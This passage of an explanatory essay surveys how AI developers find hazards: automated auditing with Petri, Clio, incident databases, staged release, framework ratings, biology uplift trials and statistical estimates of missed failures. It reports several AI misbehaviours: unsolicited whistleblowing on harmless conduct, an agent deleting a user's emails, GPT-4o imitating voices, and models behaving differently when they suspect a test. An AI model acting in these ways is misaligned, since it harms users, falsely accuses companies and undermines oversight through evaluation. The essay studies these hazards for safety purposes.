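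OpenAI had more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, test GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. According to OpenAI's system card for the model (August 2024), GPT-4o in rare cases began imitating the user's voice. People already worried that criminals would ask such a model to copy a voice, but in these cases nobody had asked it to. OpenAI added a program that compares the model's speech with the approved voice and stops the speech if they differ. In OpenAI's tests, the program caught every meaningful deviation.

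Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers have begun to automate some of this work. With Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user, generates the documents and tool results that the tested model sees, and can go back a few turns to try a different approach. Another model scores the transcripts so that people can read the most worrying ones first.

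Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models with 111 starting instructions. Its researchers read the transcripts and noticed that some models tried to report wrongdoing at an invented company without being told to. The researchers then tested milder cases and found that models sometimes reported plainly harmless conduct, such as releasing clean water into the sea or putting sugar in sweets. A real company that gave such a model access to email could face a false accusation, a hazard that is on none of the capability lists.

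The 111 instructions are also a list, although a much looser one than a set of capability thresholds. An auditor model can explore somewhat beyond its starting instruction, but it is unlikely to come up with Maya's duplicate filter unless something in the instruction suggests it.

### Patterns in real conversations

Once people are using a model, the developer could look for hazards in their conversations, but there are too many to read and many are private. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, has a model do the reading, in these steps:

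1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. A model gives each group a title and description, and the system drops groups that contain too few people.
4. The system arranges the remaining groups into broader and narrower topics, which analysts can browse without seeing the conversations.

Anthropic checked the method on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics it knew, and Clio recovered the topics with 94 percent accuracy.

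In real use, Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each request looked ordinary, so checking one conversation at a time gave no reason to flag them. The pattern appeared only when Clio grouped the accounts, which all used prompts with the same structure. Anthropic later applied a related method to models that operate a computer, summarising individual sessions and then summarising the summaries. An analyst can use this to spot activity such as a click farm, which does harm only through the total number of clicks.

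Clio protects privacy by dropping small groups, but this also drops rare hazards, which may be the worst ones. If three children in a month told the tutoring app about abuse at home, an analyst might never see a group for them. The developer could lower the minimum group size, but that would make it easier to work out who the children were.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database and a similar monitor run by the OECD collect reports of harm involving AI, largely from the press. A safety team can search them for incidents involving similar systems and ask whether the same thing could happen with its own.

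In 2023, lawyers suing the airline Avianca gave a New York court a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and the judge fined them $5,000. Invented facts were already a familiar hazard, but few hazard lists had described a professional filing them in court. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, later began collecting similar cases and had several hundred by the end of 2025. The press had already covered the Avianca case, and his collection showed that publicity had not stopped the problem, which is useful to anyone choosing a control.

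Court cases are unusually easy to collect because an opponent checks the citations and a judge writes down what happened. If the hospital's tool invents a test result and the patient recovers anyway, probably nobody will write about it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that incident databases built from voluntary reports tend to contain the harms that attract public attention, which may not be the most probable or the most severe. They add that past incidents will not reflect those yet to occur.

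The databases also don't record how much each system is used. Larch Air knows how many flights it operated, so it can tell whether ten long landings are many or few. A hundred reports about a chat assistant could mean that it is unusually dangerous or just that many people use it.

Aviation's voluntary reports are most useful for events that nearly caused harm, which AI incident databases cover least well. A developer could ask the hospital's doctors to report each invented test result they catch before signing. The doctors would need some assurance that nobody would use the reports against them, and the hospital would have to agree to share what it learned with the developer's other customers.

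### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives a model to its own staff or a few testers, then to a limited group of customers, and finally to everyone. At each stage, the developer watches what happens before deciding whether to continue. It can also limit how many requests each customer makes, or withhold tools such as internet access until later.

OpenAI did this with GPT-3, which it opened to selected users in June 2020 and offered only by application until November 2021. The company had worried mainly about political disinformation. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these, and others were more common than it expected. Examples included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

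This is good evidence that a developer can be wrong about which hazards matter most, even after thinking hard about them. OpenAI could correct its mistake because every request passed through its servers and it could close accounts.

### What developers have committed to

Despite these examples, developers' published safety frameworks contain very little of the fourth view. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. One group of criteria covers the search for unknown risks before release. For full marks, a company must commit to a dedicated process for finding them, both internally and with outside experts. It must also explain why the testers' time, resources, access and expertise are adequate. The internal process counts for 70 percent of the score for this group, and the external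 one for 30 percent.

Two separate criteria cover the period after release. Half the score is for having a process to look for new risks, and half is for having a way to add them to the company's risk models.

| Company | Unknown risks before release | New risks after release |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 10% | 5% |
| G42 | 7% | 25% |
| NVIDIA | 7% | 5% |
| Meta | 0% | 63% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | 0% | 10% |
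| Anthropic, xAI | 0% | 5% |
| Magic, Naver | 0% | 0% |

On this scale, 10 percent means a framework barely mentions the subject. Amazon and G42 indicate that red teaming may find new risks, and NVIDIA indicates that it may test for "emerging risks". Meta earned its much higher post-release score by describing periodic workshops on new threats and promising to design new assessments for the threats it finds. But Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's process for adding threats starts only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so it may miss a model that only helps someone carry one out.

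A company that scores zero here may still look for hazards. OpenAI and Anthropic both score zero before release, although OpenAI's testers found the imitated voices and Anthropic built Petri. Stelling and colleagues rated only the frameworks, because a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since dropped. Their example is Anthropic's published work on open-ended red teaming from 2022, which earns no credit because the framework does not mention it. The scores are therefore weak evidence of what companies do, but fairly strong evidence that outsiders cannot count on them to keep doing it.

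The raters also made judgements that others might dispute. All six worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped G42 write its framework. They gave the two groups of criteria in the table only about 6 percent of the weight in a company's overall score, and someone who held the fourth view would give them more.

SaferAI updated its company ratings in July 2026. That month, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six domains for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which drew on SaferAI's indicators for one domain, safety frameworks. Grades in that domain ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral, with OpenAI at C+. These grades can't show whether the search for unknown risks has improved, because that search falls within one of four broad indicators and each expert decided how to weigh them.

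The wording of commitments has begun to change. The European code of practice calls for open-ended testing in developers' evaluations to find unexpected behaviour. A framework summary on METR's website (2025) includes a commitment to open-ended testing "to discover unexpected behaviors and properties". Anthropic has also replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues rated. According to Anthropic, version 3.1, which took effect in April 2026, has sections on regular risk reports and their outside review.

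Finding a hazard helps only if someone then acts on it. The Future of Life Institute judges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approach their limits. They may still stop, and OpenAI did hold back training and testing jobs in August 2026. But a company with no firm commitment has to decide how much weight to give a new finding as a release date approaches.

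### When the harm comes before the lesson

Aviation has also had a serious failure to learn from events. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after software reacting to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The same aircraft had malfunctioned in the same way on its previous flight. That crew recovered, but their report left out important details. After the crash, the US regulator estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the fleet.

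Aviation had a near miss, an accident and a numerical estimate of the danger, but the response was still too slow to prevent the second crash. AI developers usually have less information and release new models far more often. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers also differ in how often they evaluate their models. A new hazard could therefore go unexamined for longer at one company than at another.

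For some harms, even a quick response would be too late. Stelling and colleagues argue that older industries became safer by learning from accidents, but that this works badly for irreversible or global harms, such as a biological weapon attack. Sheth and colleagues share the fourth view's premise that nobody can list an open-ended agent's failures in advance, and conclude that the safety work has to come before deployment. In one of their examples, an agent began deleting a user's emails after losing an instruction to ask first, and the user could not stop it remotely.

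Testing before release may miss hazards because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. BISI (2026), a think tank, lists this among the main findings in its summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Anthropic ran into the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated auditor, the model remarked that it might be in a test. The true share may be higher, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Developers can make the tests more realistic or replay real conversations. Monitoring after release avoids much of the problem because the use is real, but it finds the behaviour only once it can affect someone.

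### Where staged release limits the damage

The best reply to the objection about early harm is that a developer can release the model to a small group first. Suppose a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000 in the first month. A developer that released the model to 500 million people at once would seriously harm about 50,000 of them in that month, compared with about two if it started with 20,000 people.

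Harm to two people still matters, and the developer would have to connect their cases to the model. That is fairly easy when the harm is sudden and visible, such as when an assistant pays the wrong person. For faults of this kind the reply seems right, and a staged release would probably have caught Larch Air's refund problem at a cost of a few hundred pounds. Deciding how many uneventful trials would justify moving to the next stage is a statistical question.

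The reply does not work for a harm that is enormous the first time it happens. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, its 20,000 early users may include nobody who wants one. The trial would then go well, and the first person to misuse the model might appear only after the general release. For harms like this, the developer has to look directly for the dangerous ability, as the second view recommends.

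Trials also miss harms that develop slowly. If a lonely person takes a year to become dependent on a chat assistant, a six-week trial will end before there is anything to see. A longer trial would help, but the developer may replace the model before it ends.

Other hazards appear only when products are widely used. Maya's assistant may not interact with the tuner's until both products are common. A few thousand careful early customers also differ from the later public, which will include more children and more people in a crisis.

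Models with downloadable weights are the hardest case for this approach. A developer can first offer such a model through its own servers and learn from ordinary use, but it will learn little about versions that other people will fine-tune to remove the safeguards. After releasing the weights, the developer cannot run Clio on conversations that take place on someone else's computer, and it cannot withdraw every copy. Regulators, by contrast, could ground the 737 MAX because each aircraft had a registered owner and needed permission to fly. Nearly all the work of finding hazards therefore has to happen before the weights are released, with whatever lists and tests the developer has by then.

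## How well capability tests predict hazards

Developers have to rely mainly on tests when they decide whether to release a model's weights or whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Identifying hazards from capabilities in this way requires test scores to provide some information about harm. Some people doubt that scores can do this before someone has specified who will use the model and for what.

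Capability test scores could mislead in two ways. A model might do well on a test and still be little help to someone attempting the real task. The scores might also be accurate for the current model but not predict what the next one will be able to do.

### Biology on a screen

By early 2025, language models were beating biologists at written biology tests. For example, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the people behind a later laboratory trial (METR, 2026). While models still scored below experts, developers could use the results to help rule out danger. Once models scored above experts, the results could no longer do this, but they did not show that a model was dangerous either.

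*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could use language models' knowledge of biology. The 57 participants worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had access to several language models, while others had only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the eight problem sets without AI, and the beginners with models outperformed them on three of those four.

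The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet.

Someone who had to decide from these results whether models gave novices meaningful help, as OpenAI's biological threshold requires, would probably have said yes.

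### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the help carried over to physical work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to have the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

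The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

Nine successes in total are too few to show much in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. With so few successes, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so they pooled the evidence from all five tasks afterwards. In that analysis, a novice with models was 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so models might have made success somewhat less likely or more than doubled its likelihood.

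| What people had to do | Source | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| Solve biology problems on a computer | Zhang and colleagues | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Write a protocol for recovering a virus | AISI | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (2.8 to 7.9) |
| Complete a typical laboratory task | Hong and colleagues, pooled afterwards | 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |
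| Complete all three core laboratory tasks | Hong and colleagues, main result | 0.79 times as likely (0.24 to 2.62) |

The rows are not strictly comparable, partly because odds ratios look larger than ratios of probabilities. If 20 percent of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54 percent of the AI group had, or 2.7 times the share. Even so, AI seems to help much less with laboratory work than with on-screen tasks.

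When growing cells, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the group with models had completed 21 of them.

The trial is good evidence that models with strong test scores in mid-2025 did not greatly improve beginners' performance in a laboratory, but it is poor evidence about 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, because the models and people's skill at using them will improve.

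### What went wrong between the screen and the bench

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that text conveys badly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But experts mispredicted which tasks would be hard. Growing cells supposedly depends on skills learned from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it alone. People did much worse at assembling DNA, which includes working out on a computer which pieces fit together.

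In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right pieces of DNA, but many of them had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on part was therefore perhaps 41 percent (12 of 29) rather than 21 percent (12 of 56).

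The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes, and that newer models handle badly written questions better. The 41 percent may be too high for people in general, since those who chose correctly may also have had better manual skills. But if wrong advice made people less successful, part of the gap came from a fault in the models that a more realistic test could have found without a laboratory.

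Beginners also left some of the models' ability unused. In the on-screen study, a model alone often did better than a beginner using a model. Test questions usually come from experts, who use the right terms and can tell when an answer looks wrong, while a beginner may not know what to ask next.

Newer tests come closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of 100 routine jobs. It notes that existing benchmarks use images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary evidence. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, showed AI agents the evidence available at the time and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the criteria, which were based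 on what the laboratory decided.

That score may understate the agents' ability, because a laboratory's decision is not always the only good one and each agent tried each task only once. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint showed that they had the knowledge to do so. An expert could supply that hint and a beginner probably could not, so the same model, with the same score, would be more useful to the expert, as people who identify hazards by starting from a defined use would expect.

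AISI's own laboratory studies suggest the opposite conclusion from the trial. They found that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, as Transformer reports in *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. But some people in the trial also succeeded, both with and without models. Measuring how much the model contributed in AISI's studies would require knowing how similar people did without it.

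### Tests that resemble the harmful act

Some test results hold up outside the test. AISI scores AI-written protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that an essential part is missing. It then tried selected protocols in a laboratory and confirmed that they were feasible, so the score predicted fairly well whether the instructions could work. Hong and colleagues asked whether a beginner could carry out a whole process, which is much harder for a written test to predict.

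Capability tests should predict hazards better for hacking than for biology, because hacking requires no lab work. A model that breaks into a practice network by itself has already done most of what an attacker would want from it. In AISI's tests, models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time by 2025, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience.

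These scores still come from practice tasks. A real company may notice the intrusion, and AISI cautions that its evaluations do not cover everything that determines real-world effects. But a model that scores well on these tasks faces fewer remaining obstacles to causing harm than one that scores well in biology. OpenAI evidently thought so in August 2026, when it restricted its own staff's use of Astra before any customer had it.

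AISI has also measured how much a model can gain from the better tools its later users may have. It used SWE-bench, a set of software engineering problems, to compare models in a minimal set-up with agents that outside developers had built around them. In late 2024, the added software raised the average success rate by almost 40 percent. Historically, a new model in the minimal set-up has not matched the best agent built on the previous generation of models. A developer that tested its new model only in the minimal set-up could therefore have recorded a lower score than outsiders were already getting from an older model.

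Ziosi and colleagues add that most assessments cover one model in isolation. The beginners in the on-screen study could move between several models and check one model's answers against another's, as an attacker could.

### From a capable person to a harmful one

Even if a model did enable many beginners to finish the laboratory work, that would not be enough to cause a disease outbreak. Hong and colleagues gave their participants a laboratory and its materials, but an attacker would have to obtain both without anyone noticing.

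Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to quantify this last step in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts ("superforecasters"), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the trial's results were known, the median respondent expected 27 percent of the group with models and 12 percent of the group without them to finish the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 40 and 30 percent.

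Respondents also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, and it fell to 0.2 percent among those who answered again after seeing the results. Respondents also gave estimates for the case where a repeat of the trial found that 25 percent of people with models finished and only 5 percent of those without. The median for that case was 0.7 percent, so respondents thought that a fivefold gain in the laboratory would roughly double the risk.

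These are opinions, and most of the people who gave them had just been wrong about the trial. They are still useful because they separate how much easier a model makes a task from how much more harm will follow, which a single capability score does not distinguish. A developer could be right that its model makes a task five times easier and still be badly wrong about the increase in harm.

### Sudden abilities

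Tests of one model may also fail to give warning about the next, because some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. On some arithmetic problems, for example, scores stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply.

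Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps in model ability came from researchers' choice of metric. If an answer earns a point only when all of it is correct, steady improvement can look like a sudden jump. For example, suppose a task has ten steps and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. Raising that chance from 80% to 95% raises its chance of completing the task from about 11% to 60%.

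| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

A developer that measured only whether a model completed every step of a task would see almost no successes until the model was fairly good at each step, and then a rapid increase. The developer could have predicted that increase by measuring performance on individual steps.

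The reply makes forecasting look more feasible, but the rise is no slower. Producing a virus requires every step to work, so the harm depends on complete successes. The laboratory trial showed a similar pattern, with the AI group ahead at nearly every step but no more likely to finish. If newer models make each step a little easier, the number of people who finish could rise quickly after a period of no apparent change.

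The argument over jumps covers only one meaning of "emergence". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) distinguishes sharp improvements from abilities that developers never specifically trained a model to have. (Emergent misalignment is different because it concerns a model's behaviour, not its abilities.) An untrained ability could improve smoothly and still surprise a developer who had no reason to measure it. This seems the more serious problem for a hazard list, and changing the metric on an existing test doesn't address it.

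### Attempts at forecasting

The simplest forecast extends a trend. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks that models can complete in half of attempts, based on how long the tasks take humans. That length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. AISI gives eight months as an upper bound, so the doubling time may be shorter. Starting from one-hour tasks, models would reach four-hour tasks after 16 months if the doubling time is eight months, and 16-hour tasks if it is four.

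Scores near zero have risen quickly. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5 percent of AISI's hour-long software tasks, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40 percent. On simplified tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers, success rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. A developer that treated a 5 percent score as a safe margin would have had at most two years to prepare. These figures only cover models up to October 2025, so they are already out of date.

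People have not been good at predicting the pace of progress. Parry and colleagues note that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected, whereas in the laboratory trial most forecasters overestimated how much a model would help beginners. AI models may not predict progress any better. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), several models forecast benchmark scores for 2026 and 2027. All predicted gains, but the sizes varied widely.

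A more ambitious method is to examine a model's internals during training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) concerns a simple ability that depends on induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The researchers looked for an internal change that normally precedes the ability, and used it to forecast when the ability would appear in each training run. They also altered some runs so that the ability could never appear, to see how often the internal change would give a false alarm.

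The early change gave no false alarms in ten runs with simple artificial languages. The researchers then designed a language in which that change was useful in itself, and it gave a false alarm in all ten runs. A combination of signs gave no false alarms in either case, and the predicted timing correlated perfectly with the actual timing.

These forecasts are stronger evidence than extrapolation from past scores, because the researchers made them in advance and included cases where the right answer was "never". But the researchers knew which ability to look for and roughly which internal change came before it. It would be much harder to identify what precedes the ability to plan an attack on a power company. Someone who had tested only the simple languages would also have kept trusting an early sign that fails completely in other conditions.

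### Known lines and new kinds of ability

Some abilities improve along a known trend, such as the length of cyber task that a model can complete. For these, the developer has a test, a series of past scores and a rough idea of the level at which the ability becomes hazardous. It can set its threshold early enough to leave time for safeguards, and correct the forecast as results come in. A capability list handles such abilities reasonably well, even when the trend changes.

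A capability list can also include an ability that no model has yet. AISI was already testing for self-replication when models almost always failed at it. It also tests whether models can design plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. The models it tested could find the right sequences but struggled to put them in the right order. A model that could do the whole job would have a new ability, but the test already exists because biologists know what the job involves. Critics of capability lists sometimes overlook that an ability can be new to AI and still be easy to list, if people already do the same thing or someone has imagined a model doing it.

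Capability tests are poor at predicting new kinds of ability that nobody has thought to test. When GPT-4o began imitating its users' voices unprompted, there were no earlier scores on unprompted imitation that could have given warning. Once testers or users notice such an ability, the developer can test the next model for it. A capability list can therefore help track growth in abilities people already measure, but new entries have to come from another source.

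The combinations of abilities that Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to consider fall in between. Even if each ability improves exactly as the developer forecast, together they could make possible something the developer did not expect.

### Results that would favour one view or the other

Repeating the laboratory trial could distinguish between the two views better than another benchmark could, especially if the new trial varied both the model and the setting. Some participants could use mid-2025 models and others current ones. Within each group, some could work alone and others get a few hours of coaching from a laboratory technician.

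The second view would gain support if the newer models scored higher on tests and clearly more people finished with them, with or without coaching. The developer's score would then predict a real effect without much knowledge of the user. The result that Parry and colleagues asked about, 25 percent against 5 percent, would mean about 19 people finishing against four in a trial of the same size, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance.

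The first view would be better supported if completion stayed flat while test scores kept rising, or if coaching affected completion much more than the choice of model did. Suppose that changing the model raised completion from 6 to 8 percent, and coaching raised it from 6 to 20 percent. Evaluators would then learn more about the hazard from whether people had coaching than from the model's test scores.

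A small improvement would be weak evidence unless the trial was large. Parry and colleagues' respondents expected about 7 percent of people with models to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026. A trial would need well over a thousand people in each group to reliably distinguish 7 percent from 5 percent.

The answer may well differ by type of harm. The second view already has a good case in cyberattacks, where the test task and the harmful act are nearly the same. In biology, the 2025 trial somewhat supports the first view, though less than it did before Rodriguez and colleagues traced many of the failures to bad advice from the models. Better models could remove that obstacle without any change in the setting.

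Such trials are slow compared with the pace of model releases, and four leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. The post that METR published proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether people are still correctly interpreting the quicker tests that developers use for each release. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the well-known biology benchmarks, so money is not the main obstacle. But the proposal assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which a developer cannot do once it has published the model's weights.

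## How to estimate what a hazard list leaves out

A developer that cannot recall a model after release has a strong reason to estimate how many hazards its list has missed. It could use methods that ecologists and software testers use to estimate what they have not yet found. These methods work best for a system with a fixed use, and even for such systems, hazard lists have large gaps.

### Gaps in lists for bounded systems

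Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared two hazard identification methods at a clinic that manages patients' blood-thinning drugs. One workshop used SWIFT, the what-if technique. Another, held the same day, used healthcare failure mode and effects analysis (HFMEA), in which a team goes through a process and asks how each step could fail. The SWIFT workshop identified 61 risks and the HFMEA workshop identified 72, but each found fewer than half of the risks on the other's list. The workshops' lists also overlapped little with the risks the clinic already knew about from incident investigations, staff interviews and board discussions.

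The US Electric Power Research Institute ran a blind test of several methods, including HAZOP and STPA, on a system from a nuclear power station. According to Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, the analysts didn't know that the plant had already had an incident, and only those using STPA identified the scenario behind it. A single incident can't show what share of hazards any method finds, but the test was well designed because the analysts couldn't work backwards from the answer.

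Official lists also leave out known hazards. In 2002 the US Chemical Safety Board reviewed 167 serious incidents involving uncontrolled chemical reactions. More than half involved chemicals that federal process-safety rules did not cover, yet about 90 percent involved hazards that the published literature already described.

A list can also include a hazard but get its consequences wrong. The Boeing 787 has lithium-ion batteries with eight cells each. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2014 report, Boeing considered a short circuit inside a cell in its safety assessment, but assumed that the worst result would be smoke from that cell and that only overcharging could start a fire. Boeing estimated that a cell would release smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours.

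In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked at Boston, and nine days later another failed during a flight in Japan, forcing an emergency landing. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, so the observed rate was at least one failure per 50,000 hours, or 200 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two failures in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000. In the Boston battery, a short circuit in one cell caused overheating that spread to neighbouring cells. The investigators faulted Boeing for not designing against this and the Federal Aviation Administration for not noticing the omission.

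### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

The car industry has a standard that makes unknown hazards a target in their own right. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that can arise when nothing has broken, such as an automatic braking system that mistakes a metal bridge for an obstacle. It sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: engineers know the scenario, and the car handles it | Area 2: engineers know the scenario, and the car could cause harm in it |
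| Unknown | Area 4: nobody has considered the scenario, but the car would handle it | Area 3: nobody has considered the scenario, and the car could cause harm in it |

Engineers shrink area 2, the known unsafe scenarios, by improving the design or restricting where the system can operate. To shrink area 3, the unknown unsafe scenarios, they drive many miles on varied roads, run simulations and look for combinations of conditions that nobody has tried. When they find an unsafe scenario, it moves into area 2, where they can work on it. They can't empty area 3 and don't have to, but they do need evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

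The same four areas would suit a language model. The falsehoods that the hospital's note-drafting tool sometimes adds belong in area 2. GPT-4o's imitation of its users was in area 3 until testers heard it. But the diagram doesn't show how large each area is, so an engineer who has found twenty unsafe scenarios cannot tell from it whether two or two thousand remain.

### Failures that testers have seen once

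During the Second World War, Alan Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. It gives a partial estimate of what a hazard list leaves out.

Suppose a developer runs 2,000 test sessions with Maya's email assistant, and no session shows more than one type of failure. Some types turn up again and again, but 24 types appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next session will show a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of sessions:

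24 / 2,000 = 0.012, or 1.2 percent

This works because we can treat each session as if it were new and compare it with the other 1,999. A session would have been a surprise if it showed a type of failure that appears in none of the others. That is true of 24 of the 2,000 sessions, or 1.2 percent. If the developer released the assistant and people used it for a million sessions a day, about 12,000 of those sessions would show types of failure that the testers had never seen.

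*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the estimate's margin of error. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate is within 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N) of the true value, where N is the number of sessions. For 2,000 sessions and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 11 percentage points, so the developer could conclude only that the chance of a new type was below about 13 percent. The formula is very cautious because it has to hold for every possible pattern of failures. A rough calculation from the chance variation in a count of 24 gives a range of 0.7 to 1.7 percent.

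*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method into software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Böhme applied it to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Finding no failures in a week of fuzzing does not prove that the software is safe, and testers had no good way to judge how much that week had shown. Böhme treated each distinct behaviour of the software as a species. He ran a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates had fairly low bias and became more accurate as testing continued.

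The estimate depends heavily on how testers define a type. If they file every wrong payment under "pays the wrong person", few types will appear only once, and the estimate will be low. If they classify wrong payments by cause, such as a hijacked mailbox, a misread invoice or a duplicate name, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise, although the assistant is the same. The estimate also gives every new type equal weight, whether it is an odd greeting or an emptied bank account. It is probably most useful for comparing one month of testing with the next under the same definitions.

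### When testing finds nothing

A simpler calculation, called the rule of three, applies to a specific failure that has never appeared. After n independent sessions without the failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its rate is no higher than about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of no such failure in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

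| Test sessions without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures a day at a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Even after 10,000 clean sessions, a model could fail 300 times a day. To rule out a failure that happens once in 10 million sessions, the developer would need about 30 million clean ones. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent once a model is in wide use.

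Testers must also recognise the failure when it happens. If their software misses half the cases, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. The software is especially likely to miss a failure that nobody has thought of, because nobody has written a check for it.

The Good-Turing estimate can help a little in judging what a hazard list leaves out. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when testing has exposed no errors, the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test will expose one. An error would be new behaviour, so its chance can't exceed the chance of new behaviour overall. The tester can therefore count unusual behaviour in general without knowing what an error would look like.

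### When use is unlike the tests

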